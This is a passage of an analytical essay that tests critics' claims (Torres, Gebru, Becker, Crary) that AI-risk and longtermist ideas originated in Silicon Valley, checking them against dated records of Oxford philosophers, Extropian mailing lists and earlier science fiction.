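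Torres's most precise dates are in an encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*. Torres writes there that the movement goes back to the early 1990s, has roots in twentieth-century eugenics and nineteenth-century Russian cosmism, and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley "since about 2015". Including Russian cosmism makes the ancestry less Anglo-American than it was in the paper. The 2015 date matters more for judging Silicon Valley's role. DeepMind was already five years old by then, so on Torres's chronology the race to build AGI had begun before Silicon Valley as a whole took up the ideas, though Thiel had taken an interest earlier.

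Gebru also called California "the mecca of eugenics in the 20th century". She was talking about eugenicist undertones in AI, which she said went back to McCarthy and others who coined the term, and which many people had written about. A critic could trace a fairly strong local line from eugenics to Silicon Valley. In 1916 Lewis Terman, a Stanford psychologist and eugenicist, published the test that made IQ famous in America. His son Frederick, as Stanford's dean of engineering, did as much as anyone to create Silicon Valley. William Shockley, who brought the silicon transistor business there in the 1950s, spent his later years arguing that people with low IQs should be paid to be sterilised. The critic would still have to find some sign that any of this influenced the founders of the AI companies, three of whom were in London.

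People who retell the paper often change its starting point. An article by Dave Troy, which Torres cited in June 2023, was billed in its headline as an explanation of "The Weird Ideologies Behind Silicon Valley’s Rightward Turn". In the 2024 podcast, Torres talked about particular companies and a movement, while the host asked about "this Silicon Valley version of AGI". Even Brennan, who thinks the label is misleading, introduces the seven as beliefs "popular in Silicon Valley". David Morris, in *What is TESCREALism?*, summarizes the paper as a study of links between "crypto-authoritarian ideologies" and does not mention eugenics in the headline.

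Globaia discusses Galton, Huxley and Oxford at length, but it opens with the sentence "Silicon Valley is racing to build a machine smarter than any human." Some of its details also overstate the link to Silicon Valley. Its timeline has Yudkowsky founding the Singularity Institute in 2000 with more than $1.6 million from Thiel, but Thiel began giving only after the institute had moved from Atlanta to California. Its list of donations puts $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy next to the name of xAI, Musk's company. The money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI, so the list gives anyone skimming it the false impression that effective altruists funded xAI.

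Jaiswal summarizes the paper differently, keeping the phrase "Anglo-American" and saying only that the ideas are influential in the tech industry.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, changes the subject of the claim rather than the place. It summarises Gebru and Torres as arguing that "the intellectual roots of the AI safety movement" are connected to second-wave eugenics, but their thesis was about the goal of building AGI. Torres had partly invited this reading by telling Hendrix that AI safety as a field "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement". That is largely true of the organisations that made AI safety a profession, but the field inherited its central arguments from people who came before the movement. Globaia's timeline of Gebru and Torres's paper has 25 entries, running from Galton in 1869 to 2024, and none of them includes Turing, Good or Vinge.

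## Becker's 2025 book on tech billionaires and the future

*More Everything Forever* (2025) is by Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned science writer who lives in Berkeley. Becker argues that tech billionaires have adopted a faith that superintelligent AI will solve humanity's problems, abolish death and settle people among the stars, and that this faith serves their power. Vinge, whom Globaia left out, is one of the main figures in his account.

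The book's subtitle ends with "Silicon Valley's Crusade to Control the Fate of Humanity". A crusade in this sense is a campaign on behalf of a belief, and people can campaign for beliefs they didn't originate, as the crusaders did for Christianity. The subtitle could therefore be right about who is fighting for these ideas and still leave open who first had them.

### Salvation and endless growth

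Becker calls the faith the "ideology of technological salvation". The political scientist Henry Farrell (2025) reviewed the book for the website Lawfare in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*. He writes that believers think that if people align AI with human interests and so avert the apocalypse, technology will take care of the rest.

Becker's favourite example is climate change. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had proposed building a superintelligent machine and asking it for three things that would fix the climate. Becker compared this to asking a genie for three wishes. He answered that people already have most of the technology they need but lack the political agreement to use it, and that a superintelligence could supply that agreement only by taking over the world.

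Becker uses his physics to challenge the belief in endless growth. If energy use grows by 3 per cent a year, it doubles about every 23 years. Humanity now uses around 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. After thirteen doublings, or some 300 years, humanity would be using all the sunlight that reaches the planet, and after another 700 years or so, the Sun's entire output. Becker gave Hendrix rounder figures and said that a few thousand more years would exhaust the observable universe. Even light crosses only a small part of our own galaxy in that time, so growth would have to stop much sooner. This is a good argument against perpetual growth, but a machine could be dangerous without it.

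Becker doesn't think the billionaires are lying about the future they predict. He told Duran, in *Scientist Destroys Elon Musk's Mars Fantasy*, that by and large they "really believe it", because people find it easier to believe what suits them. Their beliefs justify giving them enormous sums of money and imply that getting richer is the best thing they could do for everyone else.

That may well explain why the ideas caught on among the rich, but not how anyone thought of them. It also has little bearing on whether they are true, since a belief can serve someone's interests and still be correct. The explanation works better for the promise of paradise than for the threat of extinction, because few companies obviously benefit from the idea that their product might kill people. Farrell answers, much as Gebru and Torres do, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can pose as the world's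 protectors.

Becker sometimes reads more into a text than its author put there. In a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman predicted that AI would make nearly everything cheap, and proposed that large companies pay an annual tax in shares, which a public fund would distribute to all adult citizens. In a passage from the book on Goodreads' *More Everything Forever Quotes*, Becker calls this total capture of the economy, "making Altman functionally the king of the United States and possibly the world". He told Duran that he based this reading on the essay's subtext and on other things Altman had said, including about his hopes for OpenAI. Becker may be right about Altman's ambitions, but the essay itself offers little proof of them, since it is mostly a tax proposal and describes a fund that holds shares in many companies.

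Becker explained the title to Hendrix with a story he nearly put in the book. At a party at a very rich person's house, the novelist Joseph Heller told his fellow novelist Kurt Vonnegut that they had something their hosts would never have, namely "enough". Becker guessed that the billionaires never feel safe, however much they own, and admitted that this was irresponsible psychoanalysis. He also thinks they are afraid of death. No doubt they are, but most people who fear death have never wanted to upload their minds, so the fear alone does not explain that wish.

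### The singularity

Becker took the title of one chapter, "Machines of Loving Grace", from a 1967 poem by the San Francisco writer Richard Brautigan, who imagined mammals and computers living together in a meadow. The poem is distinctly Californian, but the people Farrell associates with the singularity are less so. He attributes the idea to Vinge, who taught in San Diego, and says Ray Kurzweil popularised it in a 2005 book. Kurzweil ran his companies in Massachusetts, and his publisher was in New York.

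According to Publishers Weekly's short review of *More Everything Forever*, Becker attacks Kurzweil's prediction that people will recreate human consciousness digitally by 2045. Kurzweil extrapolates from the computing power that a dollar buys, which has doubled at fairly regular intervals for a long time, and he expects it and much else to keep doubling. In the interview with Duran, Becker replied that engineers had to spend more and more money each time they doubled the number of transistors on a chip, and that the doubling is over or nearly over. He also argued that technology changed daily life faster in the late nineteenth century, when a person born into a world where news travelled by horse could live to see radio.

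This is a strong reply to Kurzweil but a weaker one to Good, who did not extrapolate from a curve. A machine that designs its own successors might start a new trend after an old one had ended. Diminishing returns could still stop that trend, but the unreliability of Kurzweil's curves does not show that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

Becker also objects that intelligence is not one quantity that engineers can turn up. He is probably right that no single number captures it, but the argument for AI risk doesn't depend on such a number. A machine far better than people at computer science, persuasion and planning could be very hard to control even if nobody could say how intelligent it was overall.

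Becker's refusal to separate these claims most annoyed the British futurist David Wood, who writes dw2blog. Wood gave "three cheers" to part of the book's criticism of the believers, including its criticism of their moral certainty, but complained that Becker had defended his conclusions about AI by attacking weak imitations of the real concerns. The complaint is fair at least where Becker treats the singularity and the danger as one claim. Kurzweil, an optimist who gave the public a timetable for the singularity, originated none of the four AI risk arguments, and refuting his timetable would not refute any of them.

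### Yudkowsky and the science fiction behind the danger

According to Farrell, the book opens with Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health, immortality and something better than mansions with robot servants for everybody, along with his warning that getting AI wrong means extinction. Farrell says Yudkowsky and his circle first expected to find techniques that would keep a superior machine on humanity's side, but grew steadily more pessimistic.

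The dates in the review are imprecise. Farrell writes that Vinge in the 1990s, and Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in the 2000s, built on earlier ideas and largely developed the speculative futures on which today's debates rest. For the earlier ideas, he points to Becker's discussion of Isaac Asimov and the "Golden Age" of science fiction, from the 1930s to the 1960s. The review doesn't mention Good, although Vinge quoted him at length in the 1993 essay. It describes Bostrom only as a philosopher of effective altruism, so a reader relying on Farrell would miss both Good's paper and *Superintelligence*.

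Farrell names one work by Yudkowsky, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel of some 660,000 words in which the young wizard applies scientific method to magic. According to one of the passages on Goodreads, Yudkowsky published it online in 2010. The novel drew many readers to the Rationalist movement, so it is good evidence of how the ideas spread. He had already set out his main arguments about AI in nonfiction works from 2001, 2004 and 2008.

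Science fiction is a serious candidate for an origin. Vinge wrote novels as well as mathematics papers, and Yudkowsky has said that a passage in a collection of Vinge's stories set the course of his life when he was a teenager. Most of the proposed genealogies lack such direct testimony of influence. Asimov is a less obvious ancestor, because he disliked stories about menacing robots and invented his laws of robotics partly to get away from them. But in his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy have quietly taken control for humanity's own good, and they remove their opponents from positions of influence. Asimov was then teaching biochemistry in Boston, and *Astounding*, the magazine that printed the story, had its office in New York. If the idea of danger from AI came from the American pulp magazines, it came from the East Coast rather than from Silicon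 Valley, which the subtitle names.

Influence also ran from AI theory to science fiction. Becker told Duran that AGI is really a "science fiction dream", and gave HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of what AI meant to him as a child. The theorist I. J. Good was one of the people who advised Stanley Kubrick on the computers in that film, and Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the story credits Good by name with a breakthrough that led to machines like HAL.

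### A chapter set in Oxford

Becker's chapter on longtermism is set at Trajan House in Oxford, according to Manuel Del Río Rodríguez's *More Everything Forever*, a detailed summary of the book by an unsympathetic reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. The building housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Future of Humanity Institute and several related groups. Becker found open-plan offices, a vegan cafeteria, snack bars and a gym, and thought the place was a cross between an academic centre and a Silicon Valley start-up.

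Becker therefore uses Silicon Valley in this chapter as a comparison for Bostrom's institute. The comparison is reasonable, since *The Misfit Prodigy*, a history of the institute, also describes it as "one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world". But the institute moved into Trajan House some years after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, so the snack bars there can't have influenced the book much. The institute had already closed when Becker finished his own book, days before the American election of November 2024. It closed that April, blaming a problem that start-ups seldom have, "administrative headwinds" from Oxford's philosophy faculty.

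Becker interviewed two of the Oxford researchers. Anders Sandberg wore a medallion showing that he had arranged to have his body frozen when he dies, which prompted Becker to explain why most scientists think the procedure destroys the tissue it is meant to preserve. Toby Ord explained his work on existential risk, including his estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a century. Becker did not interview William MacAskill, the other main subject, so he worked from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

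Becker's most serious dispute with Ord and MacAskill is about climate change. He writes that they are "out of step with the scientific mainstream" on what extreme warming could do to civilisation, and cites researchers who take the danger more seriously. A commenter on Del Río Rodríguez's summary checked the notes and found that one cited a philosopher's review of MacAskill and another cited an article by Torres, who had contacted a number of climate researchers. Neither is a survey of scientific opinion. The second note matters more for the history of these ideas than for the climate question, because it shows that Becker and Torres are not wholly independent sources, and one may be following the other where they agree about longtermism.

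The chapter also includes an objection that doesn't depend on anyone's sources. Longtermists often assume that humanity is passing through a uniquely dangerous period, after which the risk of extinction will drop almost to zero. David Thorstad, a philosopher whom Becker consulted, argues that they have no good evidence for this. The assumption matters because if the risk stayed at even 1 per cent a century, humanity could expect to last about 10,000 years, and the astronomical numbers of future people would shrink accordingly. An aligned superintelligence could reduce the risk that far, but then the case for the long future rests on speculation about AI. Thorstad's objection weakens the longtermist reason for caring about AI risk more than it weakens the AI risk arguments themselves.

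Most of the rest is about money and influence. Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds, gave tens of millions of dollars to effective altruist institutions. MacAskill vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried to Elon Musk. Carrick Flynn, a candidate with ties to the movement, ran for Congress in Oregon and lost. The account builds up to the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Altman, Kurzweil and Bill Gates all signed it. The list of signatories shows that the worry was widespread by 2023, but they worked in too many places for it to show where the worry started.

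### Which evidence bears on origins

Becker draws on more kinds of evidence than the other critics, and they answer different questions:

| Evidence | Example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with believers | Sandberg and Ord in Oxford | Origin of longtermism; what believers think now |
| Science fiction | Asimov and the Golden Age writers | Origin, where an author admits the influence |
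| Philosophical and technical texts | Vinge, Kurzweil, Ord, MacAskill | Origin, if the dates and places are right |
| Executives' statements | Altman's 2021 essay | Uptake |
| Funding | Open Philanthropy's grants | Uptake |
| Political activity | Flynn's campaign; the 2023 statement | Uptake |
| Scientific rebuttal | Limits to growth; conditions on Mars; chatbot errors | Whether the beliefs are true |
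| Expert critics | Thorstad; the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell | Whether the beliefs are true |

Becker's training as a physicist is most useful in his rebuttals. Musk wants a colony on Mars as a refuge in case an asteroid hits the Earth. Becker points out that more asteroids hit Mars, and that the Earth was more hospitable than Mars even after the impact that killed off the dinosaurs. His evidence about AI dates faster. Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous* repeats his example of a chatbot producing the false claim that the Eiffel Tower was visible from Spain, which is evidence about one chatbot at one time.

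None of this shows who thought of the ideas. The most important evidence for that is in the interviews and the older texts, which point mainly to Oxford, San Diego, Massachusetts and the pulp magazines.

### Becker's own answers

In Truthdig's interview *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation*, Becker traced the ideology to "early-to-mid-20th century science fiction and various Christian apocalyptic movements", some of which held that technology would help to bring about the Second Coming. He gave Hendrix a slightly different list, adding eugenics and dating the religious and eugenic ideas to the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He said bad readings of science fiction then passed these ideas on.

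Neither list begins in Silicon Valley. A religious origin is also the hardest to document. Good came from a Jewish family in London and Yudkowsky from an Orthodox Jewish family in Chicago, so any influence from Christian prophecy must have reached them indirectly, through novels or the wider culture. That may have happened, but the end of the world is a common subject, and two people can come to it independently.

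Becker brings in the Bay Area when he talks about his own life. He met these ideas in science fiction at school, heard of Kurzweil in college and thought that hardly anyone took them seriously. Then "tech billionaires took this stuff seriously", he told Truthdig, and began giving the believers a lot of money. He moved to the Bay Area about thirteen years before the interview and realised that it was "ground zero". His account suggests that the ideas took effect there but originated elsewhere.

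Becker described the acceptance of the ideas in Silicon Valley as "uncritical and ubiquitous". Yet he told Hendrix that they are much less popular among technology companies' workers than among their chief executives, and that workers in general "haven't bought into this". If so, the ideas reflect the preferences of the region's bosses more than its culture. Becker's other cultural explanation is "engineer's disease", the belief that someone who can solve one hard technical problem can solve any problem. That isn't specific to the region either, since he illustrated it with string theorists and said that as a physicist he comes from the same culture.

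He also calls the thinkers "pet intellectuals" and "kept intellectuals" of the billionaires, which suggests that the money came first, but the main AI risk arguments came before the money. Good worked for governments and universities, Vinge had a professor's salary, and Bostrom had published the paperclip example before he had an institute that donors could fund. Yudkowsky comes closest to fitting Becker's description, since he depended on donors from 2000 onwards, but the first was his co-founder in Atlanta, and Thiel's money came later. Patrons kept these people writing and made them much better known, but didn't commission the arguments.

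### Ancestors according to the reviewers

Farrell goes furthest back, comparing the believers to the alchemists of Renaissance Prague, who persuaded the emperor Rudolf II to spend a fortune on the search for the Philosopher's Stone. He quotes a character in an Anthony Powell novel on the alchemist's dream of being "forever rich, forever young". The believers and the alchemists do have similar wishes, but that doesn't show that anyone in Berkeley got the idea from Prague. Daub's readers similarly couldn't tell who in the industry had read Schumpeter.

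Farrell's account of more recent history is better, with some slips. He says the ideas came from "a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction" and that, in Becker's account, the culture around them centres on the Bay Area. These claims can both be true, because the first is about the ideas' sources and the second is about where enthusiasts gather. But he describes Bostrom as one of several effective altruists whose focus moved from mosquito nets to the distant future. Bostrom had been writing about existential risk since 2002, nine years before effective altruism had a name. Farrell also says longtermists founded OpenAI in 2015, about two years before the word existed. Both slips place the Oxford philosophers later in the story and make them look more like members of a Californian movement than people who supplied it with ideas.

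Farrell's best suggestion is that the hope of a machine god may have persuaded people to pay for AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative, though he adds "Perhaps not." The sociologist Max Weber made a similar argument about the Calvinists, saying that their fear of damnation drove them to work and save, and so helped capitalism to begin. If Farrell is right, the ideas mattered a great deal in Silicon Valley, even if they began elsewhere.

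Another review, net.wars' *More Everything Forever* (2025), traces the wish for immortality through a friend of the reviewer who would now be 93. He first read about living long enough to live forever when he was about eight, around 1940, in science fiction so unfashionable that he hid it from his classmates. In 1992 the same reviewer had reviewed Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, which describes people who wanted to freeze the dead and copy minds into machines, among them Hans Moravec, a roboticist in Pittsburgh. Much of what Becker describes was in print before most of the billionaires he writes about had made any money.

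Some sources get the order of events wrong. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov, writing as Socrates in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths* (2025), says that the worldview began in fringe online subcultures and moved into university laboratories. That fits Rationalism, but not Good or Bostrom. According to a review quoted on Book Marks' *More Everything Forever*, longtermism underlies much of the enthusiasm for AI and space travel, but Jeff Bezos was already promoting space colonies in his high-school graduation speech in 1982. A longer version of the Truthdig article, reposted as Kritik Bakis' *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025), introduces Altman, perhaps sarcastically, as the "genius progenitor of artificial intelligence", though John McCarthy and his colleagues had named the field thirty years before Altman was born.

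### The book and its publicity

The body of Becker's book is more accurate than its cover suggests about where these ideas came from, most clearly on longtermism. In that chapter, Becker reports that the leading longtermist philosophers worked at Oxford and received money from California. The improvement is smaller for the AI risk arguments. Including Vinge and the science-fiction writers extends the history beyond the Bay Area and to a time before the billionaires, but putting Yudkowsky at the front makes the danger look like the invention of one man in Berkeley.

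The publicity is less careful, but the publisher's page for Becker still attributes the ideas to "a jumbled mix of shallow futurism and racist pseudoscience", which is an intellectual origin and not a place. It presents the "giants" of Silicon Valley as the people who claim that the ideas are scientific. In a line quoted on the same page, *Reactor Magazine* goes further and describes tech billionaires themselves as developing the religion. Melanie Mitchell, who appears in the book as a critic of surveys about AI risk, also recommends it on that page. She separates "billionaires, futurists, and utilitarian philosophers", which is a better description of the people involved.

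The bookseller Tattered Cover carries a longer version of the publisher's text, which adds that Silicon Valley's obsessions "fuel fears that overwhelm reason" and gives as an example the fear that a rogue AI will exterminate humanity. Billionaires have helped to spread that fear, but Turing broadcast a version of it twenty years before the name "Silicon Valley" appeared in print in 1971.

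## Crary's claim that longtermism began in Silicon Valley

Of the six critics, Alice Crary has made the plainest claim about where the ideas began. She is a moral philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York and a visiting fellow at an Oxford college. In April 2026 she said that longtermism "originates in Silicon Valley", though three years earlier she had traced it to Oxford.

Crary is writing about longtermism, which people can reject while still worrying about AI. But she thinks AI companies use longtermism to present their work as a service to humanity, and she treats the fear of runaway machines as part of the same tradition.

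### The accounts of 2023 and 2026

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Radical Philosophy, 2023), Crary described longtermism as "an outgrowth of Effective Altruism", which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill had founded at Oxford. Crary argued that longtermists add two claims to that movement's ethics. The first is that humanity has reached a uniquely important moment, when it could destroy itself or go on to a wonderful future. The second is that adding a happy person makes the world better. Some philosophers deny this because they think what matters is how well people's lives go, not how many people there are.

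Crary called population ethics "the original home of longtermism". The field covers questions such as whether extra people make the world better, and she traced the idea of it to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit, who spent his career at Oxford, ended the book by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent the existence of everyone who might have lived later.

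Crary mentioned Silicon Valley in the 2023 article as a place where longtermism had influence. She also called longtermism "the brainchild of a group of white men at an elite university", though she said this was not the basis of her objections.

The newer account first appears in Crary's speech *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering* (2026), given at the Oxford Union, a debating society, on 5 March 2026. She told the audience that what "here at Oxford is called 'longtermism'" stems from the Silicon Valley transhumanism of the 1990s. Six weeks later she gave a longer history in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), a talk at a public event of a Dutch research programme on the ethics of technology. She said there that people describe longtermism as a late form of effective altruism and so leave out the movement's "roots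 in AI circles", but she did not mention that she had described it that way herself.

Crary posted both talks on her website, and neither seems to have been published in a journal or book. She may be writing a longer version, since the abstract for a Royal Institute of Philosophy public lecture in Dublin, *If you're not outraged about AI, you're not paying attention*, says she is working on longtermism. The undated abstract doesn't mention a region, and its description of longtermists as "effective altruists focused on the long-term future" is closer to her 2023 account.

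Crary's history is also not independent of Torres's. She thanked Torres for correspondence about the 2023 article and for corrections to a draft of the Oxford Union speech. The April talk traces much the same history as Gebru and Torres, from the Extropians through Bostrom to the AI companies, but leaves out eugenics, where their account begins.

### The steps, with dates and places

Crary's April account begins with the Extropians' email list. Ray Kurzweil and Eliezer Yudkowsky were on the list in the 1990s, and Bostrom joined it as a graduate student. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and began to restate transhumanist ideas in a form that academic philosophers would accept. His papers of 2002 and 2003 contained the first formulation of longtermism.

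Meanwhile, she says, Yudkowsky started two blogs about reasoning well, and in 2007 he used the phrase "effective altruism", four years before Ord and MacAskill named their movement. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of the blogs by 2009. Crary concludes that "Longtermism comes before not after EA", and that Ord and MacAskill later wrote popular books about longtermism without mentioning transhumanism.

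She gives a date for most of these events but seldom says where they happened. In order, they are:

| Event | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Extropian email list begins | 1991 | Institute in the Los Angeles area; subscribers in several countries |
| Bostrom joins the list | Mid-1990s | London, where he was a graduate student |
| World Transhumanist Association | 1998 | Britain, where both founders lived |
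| Bostrom's paper on existential risk | 2002 | Yale |
| Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" | 2003 | Oxford |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford |
| Bostrom and Ord's joint paper on human enhancement | 2006 | Oxford |
| First Singularity Summit | 2006 | Stanford University |
| Yudkowsky's post | 2007 | Bay Area author; blog sponsored by the Oxford institute |
| Ord active on Yudkowsky's blog | 2009 | Ord in Oxford; Yudkowsky in the Bay Area |
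| Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can | 2009 | Oxford |
| MacAskill coins "longtermism" | 2017 | Oxford |

The first of these events that clearly took place in Silicon Valley is the Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Thiel started. Bostrom spoke there, which is good evidence that he had friends and an audience in the region. But by then he had published both papers and opened his institute.

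Yudkowsky moved to the Bay Area a little earlier. Crary introduces him as co-founder of the "Berkeley-based" Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is accurate today, but the institute was in Atlanta until 2005. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom worked in Silicon Valley in the years when they were reading each other's messages on the Extropian list.

Crary's account of the order of events is better supported. Bostrom argued for putting the far future first years before effective altruism had a name, so his argument can't have grown out of that movement, as her 2023 article said it did. But it doesn't follow that the idea came from California, because Bostrom was at Oxford when he published "Astronomical Waste".

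### The blogs and effective altruism

Crary's account is weakest where it links effective altruism to Yudkowsky's blogs. Crary dates the blogs to "the early 2000s", but the first, *Overcoming Bias*, began in late 2006, and LessWrong followed in 2009. The other main author of *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson, taught in Virginia.

The 2007 post that Crary links to, "Scope Insensitivity", discusses a study in which researchers asked three groups of people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who wants to be "an effective altruist" has to pay attention to the number of zeroes. He was using the phrase as an ordinary description, and the post doesn't mention AI. Effective altruists would have agreed with him, but the post doesn't show that they got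 the idea or the name from him.

Crary's only claim about Ord is that he "would have been aware" of these ideas in 2009. No doubt he was, but that year he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asked its members to give a tenth of their income to fight global poverty. That would be an odd place to start if he had taken his priorities from Yudkowsky. Crary partly concedes this when she says that effective altruism "wasn't AI-oriented".

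Gleiberman tells a similar story to Crary's but has better evidence. In 2002 Yudkowsky's institute asked on its website, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" It told donors that helping to bring about superhuman intelligence was the most effective way it knew to use a given sum of money to benefit the greatest number of people. In 2006 Aubrey de Grey, who was trying to cure ageing, used "arithmetic" to argue that his research would save more lives than feeding the starving. Transhumanists were therefore comparing charities by how much good a donation would do, well before Ord and MacAskill founded any organisations. However, the institute was then in Atlanta and de Grey worked in Cambridge, England, not in Silicon Valley.

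### What Bostrom added

Crary says that Bostrom "converted disreputable Silicon Valley transhumanism into mainstream analytic philosophy". Bostrom also changed the argument, though this description makes it sound as if he only restated it.

"Astronomical Waste" begins with a calculation that would have appealed to Extropians. In a passage that Gleiberman quotes, Bostrom estimates that more than 10²⁹ additional people could live if people settled the nearby galaxies one second sooner. He concluded that being careful matters more than hurrying, because the galaxies will last for billions of years and even a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1 per cent of the time available. Reducing the chance of never getting there by a single percentage point is therefore worth more than arriving ten million years sooner. For a utilitarian, he wrote, the first four priorities should all be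 to reduce existential risk.

In March 1997 Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropians, sent the list a notice describing the group's aims and publications. The notice, *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997), included developing artificial intelligence among the goals, along with moving "off-planet", and did not suggest that AI might be dangerous. Gleiberman says that Bostrom and others later created new organisations partly to get away from the Extropians' libertarian politics and unlimited optimism about technology. These included the World Transhumanist Association, which Crary presents as the next step after the Extropians.

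Bostrom's argument depends on a picture of the future, with superintelligent machines and settled galaxies, and a moral theory on which it is better for more happy people to exist. He shared the picture with the Extropians, but the theory came from philosophers. Parfit had set out its problems in 1984, four years before the first issue of the Extropians' magazine, and J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian working in Australia, had argued in 1973 that it was "temporally parochial" to count future generations for less. In 2023 Crary explained the ethics well but said almost nothing about where the picture came from. In 2026 she traced the picture but said almost nothing about where the moral theory came from. She still discusses population ethics in the April talk, but as a reason to reject longtermism rather than as part of its history.

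The same talk contains a more modest claim, that the views which "inspired" longtermism circulated in Silicon Valley decades earlier. This is much easier to defend than the claim that longtermism originated there, because the Extropians had members in the region and Bostrom learnt a lot from them.

### Why lists and blogs matter

A defender of Crary could reply that journals and university presses are the wrong place to look. People usually argue about an idea for years before one of them publishes it, and by the 1990s much of that argument took place online. A historian who relied only on academic publications would credit Bostrom and Oxford with ideas that amateurs had already worked out on a mailing list, and would miss most of Yudkowsky's work, since he had no university post and published much of it himself.

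There is good evidence for Crary's claim. On 1 September 1999 Yudkowsky, who was 19, asked the Extropian list who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, how they became non-profits and where they found their first donors (Yudkowsky 1999, *History of ExI and Foresight?*). "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know", he wrote. He co-founded the Singularity Institute the following year. The Foresight Institute promoted nanotechnology from Palo Alto, so one of his two models was in Silicon Valley.

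The acknowledgements in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk, one of the field's founding papers, support Crary's claim better than the post about birds does, but she doesn't mention them. Bostrom thanked an audience at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto, in Silicon Valley, where he had tried out the paper in April 2001, a year before it appeared. Among the people who had sent comments, he named Hanson and Brian Atkins, a co-founder of Yudkowsky's institute. He also thanked Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine Crary treats as the official but incomplete origin of effective altruism.

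The informal record could change the account of where longtermism began, but it can't change the account of where the oldest AI risk arguments came from. The Extropian list began in 1991, 26 years after Good's paper on the intelligence explosion and 40 years after Turing's broadcasts.

Crary doesn't quote any messages from the list, though much of it survives. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* announces a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages covering 20 years. To support her claim, a researcher would look for messages from before 2002 arguing that the number of future lives makes preventing extinction the first priority, then find out who sent them and where they lived. If the senders were programmers in Silicon Valley, Crary would be right about longtermism, and a list of publications could not have shown it.

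### Where an email list is

The Extropian list had a Californian address, but it was over 300 miles from Silicon Valley. More's notice gives it as a suite in Marina del Rey, on the coast at Los Angeles. More had come to the city for a doctorate at the University of Southern California.

He had grown up in Bristol and taken his first degree at Oxford. The Observer (1995) reported that while he was a student there he became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American company that freezes the dead in the hope of reviving them. Nothing suggests that he learnt any of this from his tutors, so his time at Oxford is a poor reason to trace the Extropians back to the university. Bostrom's subscription to a mailing list is about as poor a reason to trace his papers to Silicon Valley.

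The group did have an active branch in Silicon Valley. Its first conference was at a hotel in Sunnyvale in the spring of 1994. The night before, Russell Whitaker, who worked for the computer maker Silicon Graphics in Mountain View, gave a party at his shared house in Cupertino. In *Pre-Extro I conference party 29 April 94*, Whitaker (1994) invited Extropians, "cypherpunks" (who campaigned for private encryption) and "other fellow travellers". The second conference was in Santa Monica, near Los Angeles, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky of MIT as the main speaker. The third was planned for San Jose, so two of the first three were held or planned in Silicon Valley, even on the strict definition.

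Messages to the Extropians mailing list also came from outside Silicon Valley. A subscriber in Honolulu forwarded the list's own statistics for a quiet stretch in the early summer of 1994, when 21 people posted 24 messages. *Extropians List Statistics 5/23* (Wilson, 1994) shows 13 personal addresses among the most active. Three belonged to internet services based in the Bay Area, and three to universities or services in and around Boston. Others were at the University of Southern California, at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh and with a British provider. These addresses don't suggest a Silicon Valley discussion group with a few outsiders. But the sample is tiny, and an address is weak evidence of where someone lived, since people could use the big commercial services from almost anywhere.

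An email list could be located by the organisation that runs it, by its members' homes or by the places where they meet. The Extropians' organisation was in Los Angeles, its list members lived across much of the United States and in some other countries, and they met in Silicon Valley and Los Angeles. Where a person was when they had an idea is a better guide to where the idea began, just as nobody says that an article in *Minds and Machines* comes from wherever the publisher has its office.

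Gleiberman avoids the problem by calling the circle around Yudkowsky and Bostrom an "initially online subculture" and placing its rich supporters in Silicon Valley. She does describe the Extropians' politics as a mixture of San Francisco bohemianism and Silicon Valley libertarianism, but she relies for that on Barbrook and Cameron, who were writing from London.

Crary might mean a culture rather than a place. Her description of Silicon Valley transhumanism as "staunchly libertarian" fits More's notice, which advertised articles on smart drugs, the abolition of income tax and which industries would make good investments. The cultural reading would also help explain why technology billionaires took so readily to longtermism. Elon Musk linked to "Astronomical Waste" in 2022, calling it "likely the most important paper ever written", and on Crary's account, which is plausible, he was admiring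 a respectable version of what people like him already believed. But if "Silicon Valley" includes a philosopher from Bristol living in Los Angeles and a graduate student in London, the term no longer identifies where longtermism began.

Bay Area Extropians also had their own email list for local news. When Whitaker sent his party invitation to the list in 1994, its address was on a computer at MIT.

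## The six accounts compared with the record

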